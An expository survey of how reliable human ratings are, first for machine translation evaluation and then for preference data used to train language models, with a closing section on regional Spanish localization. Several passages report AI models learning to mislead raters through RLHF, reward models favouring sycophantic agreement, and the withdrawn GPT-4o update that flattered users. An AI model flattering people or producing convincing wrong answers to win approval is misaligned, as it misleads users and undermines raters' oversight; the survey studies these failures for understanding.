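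*Crowdsourcing for Evaluating Machine Translation Quality* (Goto, Lin and Ishida, 2014) compared a crowd with professionals. Both groups scored English translations of Chinese patents from 1 to 5 for meaning and fluency. The crowd's average scores matched the professionals' well, and ten source sentences were enough to identify the best translation system. A cheap crowd was apparently a reasonable substitute for professionals in evaluating the machine translation of that time.

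### Professionals re-rate the 2020 contest

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) got very different results a few years later in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professionals rate ten translations of each of two test sets from WMT 2020. One set had 1,418 segments (each a sentence or a few) of English news for translation into German, and the other had 2,000 segments of Chinese news for translation into English. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones.

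Six professionals per language pair read the segments within their full documents and marked up to five errors in each segment, labeling each error's type and severity under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a hopelessly garbled segment. Three professionals rated every segment, and the segment's score was the average of their ratings.

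Freitag and colleagues also asked crowd workers and six other professionals to give plain scores from 0 to 6. Both groups did the same task, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of who is rating, although the crowd gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three.

Readers can use the published rankings to count how many pairs of translations each method put in the same order as the error marks did. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

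| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Official contest ratings | 29 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd, scores from 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, scores from 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between the official ratings and the error marks for German, and a negative one for Chinese. The negative correlation comes mainly from one human translation, which ranked last of nine in the official ratings but ahead of every machine translation in the error marks. Without it, the two rankings agree on 18 of the 28 remaining pairs. The official raters for Chinese were crowd workers who compared each translation with another human translation, not with the Chinese text, so they may have penalised good translations for being worded differently.

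The German results are less unfavorable to crowd workers than the paper's summary suggests, because researchers and translators, not crowd workers, supplied the official German ratings. The 276 crowd workers who used the simple scale came much closer to the professionals' ranking, but they greatly underestimated the differences in quality. They gave the best human translation 5.31 and the best machine translation 5.11, a gap of 0.20, while professionals using the same scale gave them 5.16 and 3.95, a gap of 1.21. For Chinese, the crowd gave its highest score to a machine translation.

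Castilho and colleagues had found the same leniency in 2017, in a comparison covering 11 languages. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports that crowd workers in that comparison gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and changed very little when asked to correct them. The proposed explanation is that people who don't know much about translation overlook subtle differences and accept sentences that are hard to fix.

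Crowds also seem to prefer literal translations. One of the German versions was an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. It came last of ten in the official ratings and fifth in the crowd's, but both groups of professionals ranked it third, behind only the two ordinary human translations.

Automatic metrics such as BLEU did surprisingly well at ranking machine translation systems against one another. Their average correlation with the professionals' error marks was 0.88 for German and 0.55 for Chinese, and almost all of them tracked the error marks better than the official human ratings did. But when human translations were included, the metrics' average rank correlation with the error marks fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. A developer who replaced the crowd with these metrics would have saved money but still would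 not have learned that the human translations were better.

The professionals weren't perfectly consistent either. The two methods they used agreed when comparing systems, but their scores for single segments had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. The strictest of the six Chinese-to-English raters deducted 1.8 times as many points as the most lenient. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking requires 951 rated segments per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese, which is expensive with professionals.

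### Claims that machines had matched human translators

In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity, because bilingual crowd workers had rated its news translations about as highly as those by professionals. A later study retested the claim on the same translations. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers ranked a human translation, Microsoft's and an older one from Google. The professionals rated the human version significantly above Microsoft's. The researchers also ranked it first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement was low in both groups, with a kappa of 0.25 among the professionals and 0.13 among the researchers.

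A second experiment used only professionals and varied how much of the text they could read. They were asked which translation conveyed the meaning better. For isolated sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, which is not a significant difference. For whole documents, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. In one article, Microsoft's system translated the name of the same event as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who sees only the second sentence may not suspect an error. So using professionals would not have corrected Microsoft's result if they had rated one sentence at a time.

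Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, examined three similar claims from WMT 2019. For English to Russian, both translators and non-translators preferred the human version, so neither group's judgments supported the claim of parity. For English to German, translators were almost evenly divided, which supported parity but not the official finding that the machine was better. Translators and non-translators disagreed most on German to English. The only non-translator preferred the machine to one of the human translations by 66% to 19%, while the two translators preferred the human translation by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%.

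One non-translator is weak evidence, and the result also depended on which human translation the machine's was compared with. The translators judged the machine translation about as good as another human version of the same text.

### Large gaps and subtle errors

A natural explanation is that crowds were good enough when machine translations were often visibly broken and the systems differed a lot, but not once the output became fluent. The dates and the frequency of serious errors are consistent with this. In the 2020 data, major errors accounted for 0.22 penalty points per segment in the best human translation into German and 0.94 in the best machine translation. Each major error counts for five points, so the human translation had about one in every 23 segments and the machine translation about one in every five. A rater who skims could easily read several segments without seeing any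 evidence of the difference.

The size of the quality gap between translations doesn't fully explain when the crowd agrees with professionals. For Chinese to English, the crowd correctly placed the two worst machine systems last, although the better of them was only 0.07 points behind the next system. Yet it scored five machine systems above a human translation that professionals rated 1.4 to 1.8 points better. The crowd's scores were close together, so some of this may be chance, but the type of difference seems to matter as much as its size. Crowd workers notice awkward English, but they are less likely to notice that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning, or that a free translation is accurate.

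Experience is also hard to separate from time. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups rate eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT 2024. One group, native Russian speakers with advanced English, used practically the same method as the original raters. The other, 13 professional translators, used a more detailed method.

| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
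|---|---|---|
| Original WMT raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Native speakers with advanced English | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The original raters' scores showed no statistically significant differences among seven of the eight translations. The professionals' scores divided the eight into seven distinct levels and put the human translation first, just ahead of the best machine translation. All three groups agreed on the worst system, which is consistent with large gaps being easy to see.

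Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing good raters may matter more than the rating method. But the native speakers also took more than four times as long as the original raters and had extra examples of major and minor errors, so their better English may not be the only reason they marked more errors. The additional marks may not all be real errors. Most of the team works for Yandex, whose system was one of the eight systems, though its rank hardly changed.

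### Who judges translations now

By 2025 WMT's judges ranged from professional translators to a selected crowd. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that paid workers with a good record on the Toloka platform judged six of the 16 language pairs. The organisers dropped the usual quality checks as costly and unreliable. Instead, for most languages, they gave all raters one task in common so that they could compare them, and collected two ratings for each segment.

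Fifteen of the language pairs included a human translation, whose rank varied with the type of rater. The top group in this table contains the best-rated translation and any that the ratings could not distinguish from it.

| Raters | Language pairs | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators and linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Selected paid crowd | 6 | 1 |
| Linguists, researchers and students at Charles University | 3 | 0 |

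This fits the older finding that professionals value human translations more, but doesn't prove it, because each group judged different languages and the human translations probably varied in quality. English to Chinese is a clear exception, as professionals ranked ten machine systems above the human translation. The 2020 findings that machines lagged behind human translators therefore no longer hold for many language pairs, even with professional judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten language pairs.

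High agreement between raters did not indicate expertise. The correlation between raters was 0.96 for the crowd workers who judged Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for the professionals who judged Chinese. The Arabic systems' average scores ranged from 0.9 to 78.5, so almost anyone could tell the good systems from the bad, while the Chinese systems' averages ranged only from 70.5 to 88.4.

Four crowd workers had a correlation of 0.57 for Serbian, and a researcher with translation experience examined their marks. The workers had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised translations for using the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic, with scores ranging from 10 to 90. When the researcher re-rated 40 documents, two of the top five machines did notably worse and the human translation appeared to have been underrated, though this was only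 one person's opinion.

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every entry in 2026 and to show raters several translations together. The released data contain 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors, according to *In the Blind* (2026), and attention checks have returned. The organisers also encouraged translators to start from machine output when preparing the human versions, and planned to have no human versions for many languages. This will make comparisons between people and machines harder to interpret.

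*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the side-by-side format with professional English-to-Japanese translators. Seeing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100, which is still large for professionals.

The format also affected the ranking. The human translation came fifth of ten when the professionals saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at once. At WMT 2025, other professionals had ranked the human translation clearly first for the same language pair, in a test that also included fiction. A panel of professionals is a better standard than a crowd for judging subtle errors, but another panel may reach a different result.

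Automatic evaluation has improved too. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a language-model evaluator that finds errors about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. It also ranks translations better than less qualified human assessors. If a program is both cheaper and more accurate than the crowd, the crowd's low price matters less.

### Crowd and specialist ratings of language models

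Answers from language models are usually fluent, so the translation results suggest that ordinary raters will overlook errors in them too. For example, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, because they mostly judged style, which the models had learned to copy. On tests of factual knowledge and other skills, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

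An assertive tone can also mislead raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive tones, then annotated the errors themselves and compared their annotations with those of crowd workers. The crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. A reward model trained on such judgments could teach a language model to sound confident whether or not it is right.

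In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions or programming tasks were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The programming raters had relevant experience, so some skill is not enough when time is short. This resembles the contrast between WMT's 34 seconds per segment and the professionals' six minutes.

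Length and formatting also influence ordinary users' votes. When Chatbot Arena began to adjust its ranking for style in August 2024, answer length mattered most among the style features it measured. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. When the released version was ranked later, it placed around 32nd. Users may enjoy a long, friendly answer, in which case their votes are a fair record of what they like but a poor guide to which model is more accurate.

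Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. The model turned out to flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later wrote that launching it had been the wrong decision.

Most of these studies compare raters with tests or known facts, not with specialists who rated the same answers. MultiPref includes both crowd and expert raters, but its two experts disagree so often that a crowd worker who disagrees with one of them half the time does no worse than the other expert. Developers who want to know whether a cheaper crowd is good enough can have several specialists judge a sample of the same answers, with enough time to check the facts. They should then compare the size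 of the differences as well as the rankings, since the German crowd of 2020 got the order almost right but wrongly rated the machines nearly as good as the translators.

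## Training models on ratings of translations

Another way to test whether ratings are good enough is to train a model on them and see if it improves. Several researchers tried this with machine translation in 2017 and 2018, before the method was common for chatbots. They had reference translations for their test sentences, so they could check whether the translations had improved or only their predicted ratings had.

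### Star ratings from eBay shoppers

Kreutzer and colleagues started with an English-to-Spanish system that had not been trained on product titles. They tried to improve its translations of eBay titles by using 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to translations from eBay's own system.

The shoppers' ratings were almost uncorrelated with those of the bilingual annotators, with a rank correlation of −0.05 between the two groups' averages. For example, shoppers gave one title for bean seeds a single star, while the annotators gave it 4.66 on average. But the annotators agreed little with one another, so the shoppers' ratings are not the only reason for the lack of correlation.

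Shoppers had no instructions about what the stars meant. They may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience with the seller. Only 34% of the titles had more than one rating, so such influences had little chance to average out.

The researchers then trained the system in several ways:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
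| Random ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Star ratings and a reward model | 28.41 |
| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all the rated translations | 34.47 |

Training on real ratings worked no better than training on random ones. Adding a reward model raised the predicted rating from 53.9 to 55.4, but it left BLEU almost unchanged and increased the number of edits needed to match the reference translations from 58 to 64 per 100 words. The reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults, and training favoured those translations.

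Training the system to imitate the five-star translations added six points, but imitating a random selection worked about as well, and imitating all the translations worked slightly better. The system had evidently benefited from seeing how eBay translated product titles, and choosing translations by their ratings had no measurable benefit. Without the random selection as a control, the researchers could easily have credited the whole improvement to the shoppers' ratings.

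### What search queries added

eBay also had feedback that shoppers gave without being asked. Suppose a Spanish shopper searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle padlock). The site translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. When the shopper clicks on a title, the site records it together with the query. Kreutzer and colleagues kept 164,065 of these records, about 15% of the total, after removing those in which the query and the product title matched badly or the query was the same in both languages.

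One of the clicked titles contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura", another word for a lock, instead of "candado", so it contained half the words in the query. In training, the system received a reward for each word that matched the shopper's query.

This raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles to 68.1%, compared with 63.2% for a system that only imitated the clicked translations and 46.0% for the original system. BLEU rose to 34.52, a statistically significant but very small gain over the 34.39 from imitation alone. As with the star ratings, nearly all of the six-point BLEU improvement over the original system came from exposure to product titles.

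The queries still gave the system information that the star ratings didn't. A shopper typed the query in their own language, before seeing any translation, to find something they wanted. The click then suggested that the product was relevant, so the shopper's words probably belonged in its title. A two-star rating doesn't identify the faulty word or even show that the translation was the problem.

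Clicks alone would have been much less useful, since every title in the data had received one. The queries were also an incomplete standard. A system trained only on the reward would have learned to write titles containing only the words of the query, so Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine the reward with ordinary training.

### Careful ratings of 800 translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether better ratings would help. University students fluent in German and English judged 800 translations of sentences from TED talks, two for each German sentence. Sixteen rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs, with the option of no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether the students were consistent.

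| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, with standardised scales | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16) | 0.39 (5 of 14) |
| Each rater with himself or herself, average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Standardising means subtracting a rater's average from each of their ratings and dividing by the spread of those ratings. If one student averages 4 and another averages 3, both with a spread of 1, then a 5 from the first and a 4 from the second both become +1. This removes differences in strictness, which don't affect comparisons. The larger rise, to 0.51, came from dropping the half of the raters who often contradicted themselves.

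The researchers trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to improve a translation system, raising its BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1. Training directly on the rated translations, without a reward model, raised the score only to 27.5, because the system could not get scores for any new translations it produced.

The small number of rated translations was apparently a much bigger limitation than the students' inconsistency. When the researchers replaced the students' ratings with scores calculated from reference translations, for the same set of translations, BLEU reached 28.2, only 0.1 points higher. When they calculated such a score for every new translation, BLEU reached 32.5. Dropping the inconsistent raters nearly doubled agreement but didn't raise BLEU any further.

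So a small set of careful ratings helped where a huge set of shoppers' ratings had failed. But the 800 translations may not explain all of the improvement. The reward model also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatically calculated scores, which supplied about 80% of its training batches. The researchers had also picked pairs that differed clearly in quality, which should have made the students' task easier.

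### Ratings against comparisons

Training on comparisons raised BLEU to 27.8, while training on ratings raised it to 28.1. Students found comparing slightly easier and were somewhat more consistent at it, though the difference in consistency could be chance. But comparing 400 pairs of translations provides only 400 choices, while rating each translation provides 800 scores. A choice between two translations also doesn't show whether both are good or both are terrible.

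Lambert reports that chatbot developers have nevertheless settled on comparisons. Results from thirty students and one reward model design are weak evidence against that choice. In translation evaluation, WMT went the other way and replaced its rankings with scores and error marks. This may be because a translation can in principle get full marks for conveying everything in the source, whereas it is hard to say what a perfect answer to an open question would contain.

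Graded comparisons combine some advantages of both. Raters say whether an answer is slightly or much better, and developers have mostly used hand-chosen numbers to build this difference into the reward model's training. Meta's Llama 2 project, for instance, tried adding 3 points to the required reward gap for "significantly better" and 1 point for "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the thresholds between grades from the raters' data.

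Suppose "slightly better" starts at a reward gap of 0.5 and "much better" at 2. If one answer's reward is 2 points higher, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater will call it "much better", a 32% chance of "slightly better", and an 18% chance of a tie or the opposite preference. On new comparisons, the predicted grade was within one step of the rater's about 85% of the time. The resulting reward models matched or beat those with hand-picked numbers, so the strength of a preference seems worth recording.

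### Simulated raters

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) studied rater error. They trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems on about 165,000 sentences each, using BLEU scores in place of human ratings, and distorted the scores in three ways.

Rounding the scores to six levels made no difference, and the systems still improved by at least a point when each translation received only a pass or fail.

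Random variation in the ratings was more damaging. The researchers matched it to the variation in real ratings by Mechanical Turk workers, where one person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation that averaged 50 out of 100. This much variation reduced the improvement from training by about 30%, while a fifth as much variation had no noticeable effect.

The researchers imitated harsh and generous raters by raising each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power. Squaring turns 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.3 into 0.09, as a harsh rater might. In most settings the systems kept at least 90% of the improvement. Only extreme harshness, with scores raised to the fourth power, did serious damage.

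Systematic errors can still do harm. Harshness of this kind changes every score but never the order, so the better translation still gets the higher reward. The simulation included no raters who prefer long translations, a bias that does change the order.

### More items or more judgments per item

A project with a fixed budget can collect one judgment on each of many items or several judgments on each of fewer items. The simulation offers some support for collecting single judgments, since training on one very noisy score per translation preserved about 70% of the improvement.

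A small calculation makes the choice clearer. Suppose a model has to learn a tendency that shows only faintly in any one comparison, such as a mild preference for concrete examples. If labels are right with probability p and the errors are random, each label is worth about (2p − 1)² perfect labels. At 70% accuracy, that is 0.16, and at the 78.4% accuracy of a three-person majority, it is 0.32. So 3,000 judgments are worth

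3,000 × 0.16 = 480 perfect labels

if each covers a different comparison, but only

1,000 × 0.32 = 320 perfect labels

if three raters judge each comparison.

This assumes that comparisons are free to prepare. If preparing one costs about as much as a judgment, the two plans are equally good, and if it costs more, three judgments are better. Two answers from a chatbot usually cost far less than the dollar or more that a person charges to compare them, so single judgments make sense. If an expert has to spend an hour writing each question, judging the answers only once would be wasteful.

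Post, Callison-Burch and Osborne (2012), in *Constructing Parallel Corpora for Six Indian Languages via Crowdsourcing*, had four Mechanical Turk workers translate each sentence of popular Wikipedia articles, at $0.70 for ten sentences. For five of the languages, five other workers then voted for the best translation. The voters could evidently see differences, because in about 65% of cases all five votes went to one or two of the four translations. Random voting would produce that result only 18% of the time.

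The researchers then trained translation systems on one random translation of each sentence, on the translation with the most votes, or on all four. The table gives the BLEU scores for the better of their two types of system.

| Language | Random translation | Most votes | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 9.65 | 9.50 | 13.53 |
| Hindi | 12.61 | 12.69 | 17.29 |
| Tamil | 7.88 | 7.76 | 9.85 |
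| Telugu | 10.75 | 10.72 | 12.61 |
| Urdu | 14.63 | 16.03 | 20.99 |

Choosing the best translation clearly helped only for Urdu, and Post and colleagues found no clear case for paying for extra translations to improve quality. Training on all four translations worked much better than picking one, so translations that lost the vote were still useful training examples. They didn't test the most obvious alternative, spending the same money to translate four times as many sentences.

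More data doesn't always help, though. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference comparisons from public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small, carefully chosen set did not improve the reward model, but adding checked ones did. The calculation above assumes random errors, but AI models had labelled many of the public comparisons, and their labels probably share mistakes that don't average out.

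The same project tested how thoroughly people should check each comparison. The reward model started with an average score of 71.0 on several tests.

| What the human checkers had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for judging it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a way to run code | 74.2 |

The groups contained different comparisons, and reward models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked the comparisons. The first improvement could therefore be due to chance, but the last one is too large for that. Asking three people to glance at a program would not have replaced running it, because all three could miss the same bug.

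Comparisons that failed the checks were still useful, because a label known to be wrong can be reversed to give the correct one. Reversing the preferred answer in discarded comparisons and adding them back raised the largest model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise recommends putting more effort into each comparison when human labels are scarce. For example, a rater could pick the best of eight answers, and the developer would then compare that answer with another. When an AI judge makes labels plentiful, it recommends using fewer candidates and collecting more comparisons. But the paper may underestimate the human work. It counts three comparisons to find the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament, but three is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes seven comparisons.

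### Why shared errors grow in training

Random errors weaken what a reward model learns, but shared errors can teach it the wrong lesson, and further training then makes the model follow that lesson more closely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken. They use a standard idealised description of RLHF:

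new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average e^(βr) than the answers that don't.

Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that a landlord may enter at any time, and a model can either correct the tenant or agree. Careful raters would prefer the correction 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 point. One group of less careful raters reverses 30% of its choices at random, so the gap shrinks to 0.37 points but still favours the correction. Another less careful group finds agreement pleasant, which adds 1.5 points to the reward for agreeing, so agreement leads by 0.5 points.

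| Strength of training (β) | Model agrees, random errors | Model agrees, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 29% |
| 4 | 5% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 97% |

Stronger training still improves the model when the rating errors are random, but makes it worse when the raters share the bias. Collecting more comparisons from the biased group would only measure the bias more precisely.

The overall error rate would not reveal this danger. When a prompt contains a mistaken belief, the biased raters choose the correction 38% of the time instead of 73%. If only one prompt in twenty contains such a belief and they judge the rest well, their bias changes fewer than 2% of all labels. The other group does less harm even though it reverses 30% of its labels.

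Real reward models also learn from limited data, so random errors can give some bad answers high rewards, and training will push the model toward those answers too. This happened with the eBay ratings. More data should make these accidental high rewards rarer, but it won't remove a bias that the raters share.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on those prompts and fell on the others. They had instructed a model to agree or disagree, so the rewards for more natural answers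 might differ somewhat, but sycophancy changed in the direction their theory predicted.

They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20%. The penalty requires a program that reliably recognises such agreement, which is difficult when an answer only hints at it. Training could exploit the program's mistakes as well.

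### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users may be an example of this process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

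OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company did not publish a test of the same model without the thumbs-up data. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make flattery worse in some cases. The ratings are a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. That may go too far. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so developers could have a specialist examine answers that received one, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

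Users who rate answers to their own questions may be especially likely to reward agreement. A hired rater reading the tenant's question may know the law, but the tenant already believes the wrong answer. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues expect feedback from people who wrote the prompts to produce more sycophantic models, though they haven't tested this.

Replacing ratings with observed behaviour might not solve the problem. OpenAI's trial of the update also looked at how people used the model, and the results seemed good. eBay's search queries were useful because the shopper had stated a goal, and the translation could be checked against it. A programmer who supplies tests before asking for code provides similar feedback, since the code either passes or fails. But a user might return to a chatbot the next day because it solved their problem or because it flattered them.

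### Measuring errors in preference data

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of preference labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. If 48% of labels were random errors, the data would be almost worthless for training. Some of the labels counted as wrong may instead reflect tastes that differ from the standard used for the estimate. Errors are also more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to the paper.

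Many tests of reward models do not account for this unevenness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to reverse a fixed share of preferences chosen at random. A method that handles random errors well may still fail when raters consistently favour confident or agreeable answers.

Human judgments can even be wrong more often than random guesses. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined people's comparisons of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. Their choices contradicted the programmed reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. By that measure, a majority vote would have made the labels even worse. Perhaps the raters were judging how natural the movement looked.

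*CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few carefully checked labels to correct a larger, less reliable set, much as Zaidan and Callison-Burch used professional translations for a tenth of their sentences. If one prompt in twenty contains a mistaken belief, a random sample of 200 comparisons to check will include only about ten such prompts, too few to measure a bias towards agreement. Developers who suspect that bias should check more of those prompts and choose checkers who know the correct answers.

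## When disagreement between raters is not error

Spaniards call a computer "ordenador" and Mexicans call it "computadora", so if raters split evenly between the two words, none of them has made a mistake and no checker can tell them which word is right. A checker who knows tenancy law can, however, settle a disagreement about whether a landlord may enter at any time.

The vote count alone doesn't show why raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, argues that majority votes can hide minority values, but it also warns that a rater outvoted two to one may simply have misread the post.

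### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake, the question was unclear, they had no real opinion but had to choose, or their tastes or values differ. The server and necklace examples below come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Source | Example from translation | Example from feedback on AI | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
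| Mistake | A rater overlooks that "after the vote" has become "before the vote" | A rater misses a wrong notice period in the answer to the tenant | Gold items |
| Unclear question | Some voters translate the label "Open" as a command ("Abrir"), others as a state ("Abierto") | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and another displays a command prompt | Rewording the question |
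| No real opinion | A rater has to choose between "Gracias por tu ayuda" and "Gracias por la ayuda" | A rater has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" | Repeated items |
| Taste or values | Spaniards vote for "ordenador", Mexicans for "computadora" | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one model writes 53 words and another 356 | Stable patterns, often within a group |

A rater who makes careless mistakes will probably also fail gold items. Disagreement caused by an unclear question should shrink once the organiser adds the missing information, as when Facebook split strings by gender. For example, telling voters that "Open" is a command should lead nearly all of them to choose "Abrir".

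Raters with no real opinion often change their answer when they see an item again. Careless raters do too, so repeated items work best together with gold items. A rater who passes the gold items but keeps switching between the two ways of saying thank you probably has no preference.

People with a real preference tend to keep it. A Mexican rater who votes for "computadora" will probably do so again next week, and will also prefer "celular" to "móvil" for a mobile phone. But a stable group pattern can also come from an unclear question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, so the organiser has to ask them how they understood the word.

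Zhang and colleagues looked for contested comparisons, in which raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these comparisons and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one comparison. Length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear requests were a likely cause in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

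This suggests that treating all disagreement as error is a bad idea, but the percentages are rough. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed with one another only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). They also had no category for raters without an opinion, so some of the apparent disagreements about length may have been arbitrary clicks.

### Separate versions of Spanish

Facebook dealt with some differences by keeping a separate version for Spain, with its own glossary and strings. Users of the Chilean version still had to decide how local their Spanish should be, which led to the forum discussion of slang that Jiménez-Crespo mentions. A gold item written in Madrid could not have settled this, because the answer depended on what Chileans wanted to read.

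Every additional version needs its own volunteers. Suppose 60 people work on 3,000 strings and each string needs three votes. With a single Spanish version, each person casts 150 votes. If the volunteers split into four versions with 30, 15, 10 and 5 people, each member of the smallest group has to cast 1,800.

Several open-source projects had this problem. Mozilla has Spanish versions of Firefox for Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain, but the Argentine and Spanish volunteers had merged their versions of its help site to save work. Pike, in *[es-MX] Enable Spanish (Mexico) localization on SUMO*, asked for a separate Mexican version of the site. One participant argued that help articles should use the terms in Firefox's menus, which differ between countries. But the volunteer Mozilla hoped would lead the Mexican version agreed with the other two groups to share one translation, so Mozilla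 dropped the plan.

Sharing a translation across regions can also make it less local. One volunteer translated short promotional messages for Firefox for readers in Spain. Lodolo, in *[es] Localization of snippets*, noticed that Mozilla was showing them to users of all four Spanish versions, mostly because the other versions lacked translators. The volunteer had not known this and thought the messages might sound wrong to an Argentine. She disliked giving up their local flavour but agreed to write for a wider audience.

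Blender, a free 3D graphics program, had Spanish translations for Mexico and Spain that nobody had updated for more than five months. When a developer proposed removing them, Gazzán (2012), in *Spring clean up in branches*, agreed to drop the Mexican one. He suggested that the translators in Spain might find it easier to adapt the general Spanish version, which aimed to be neutral.

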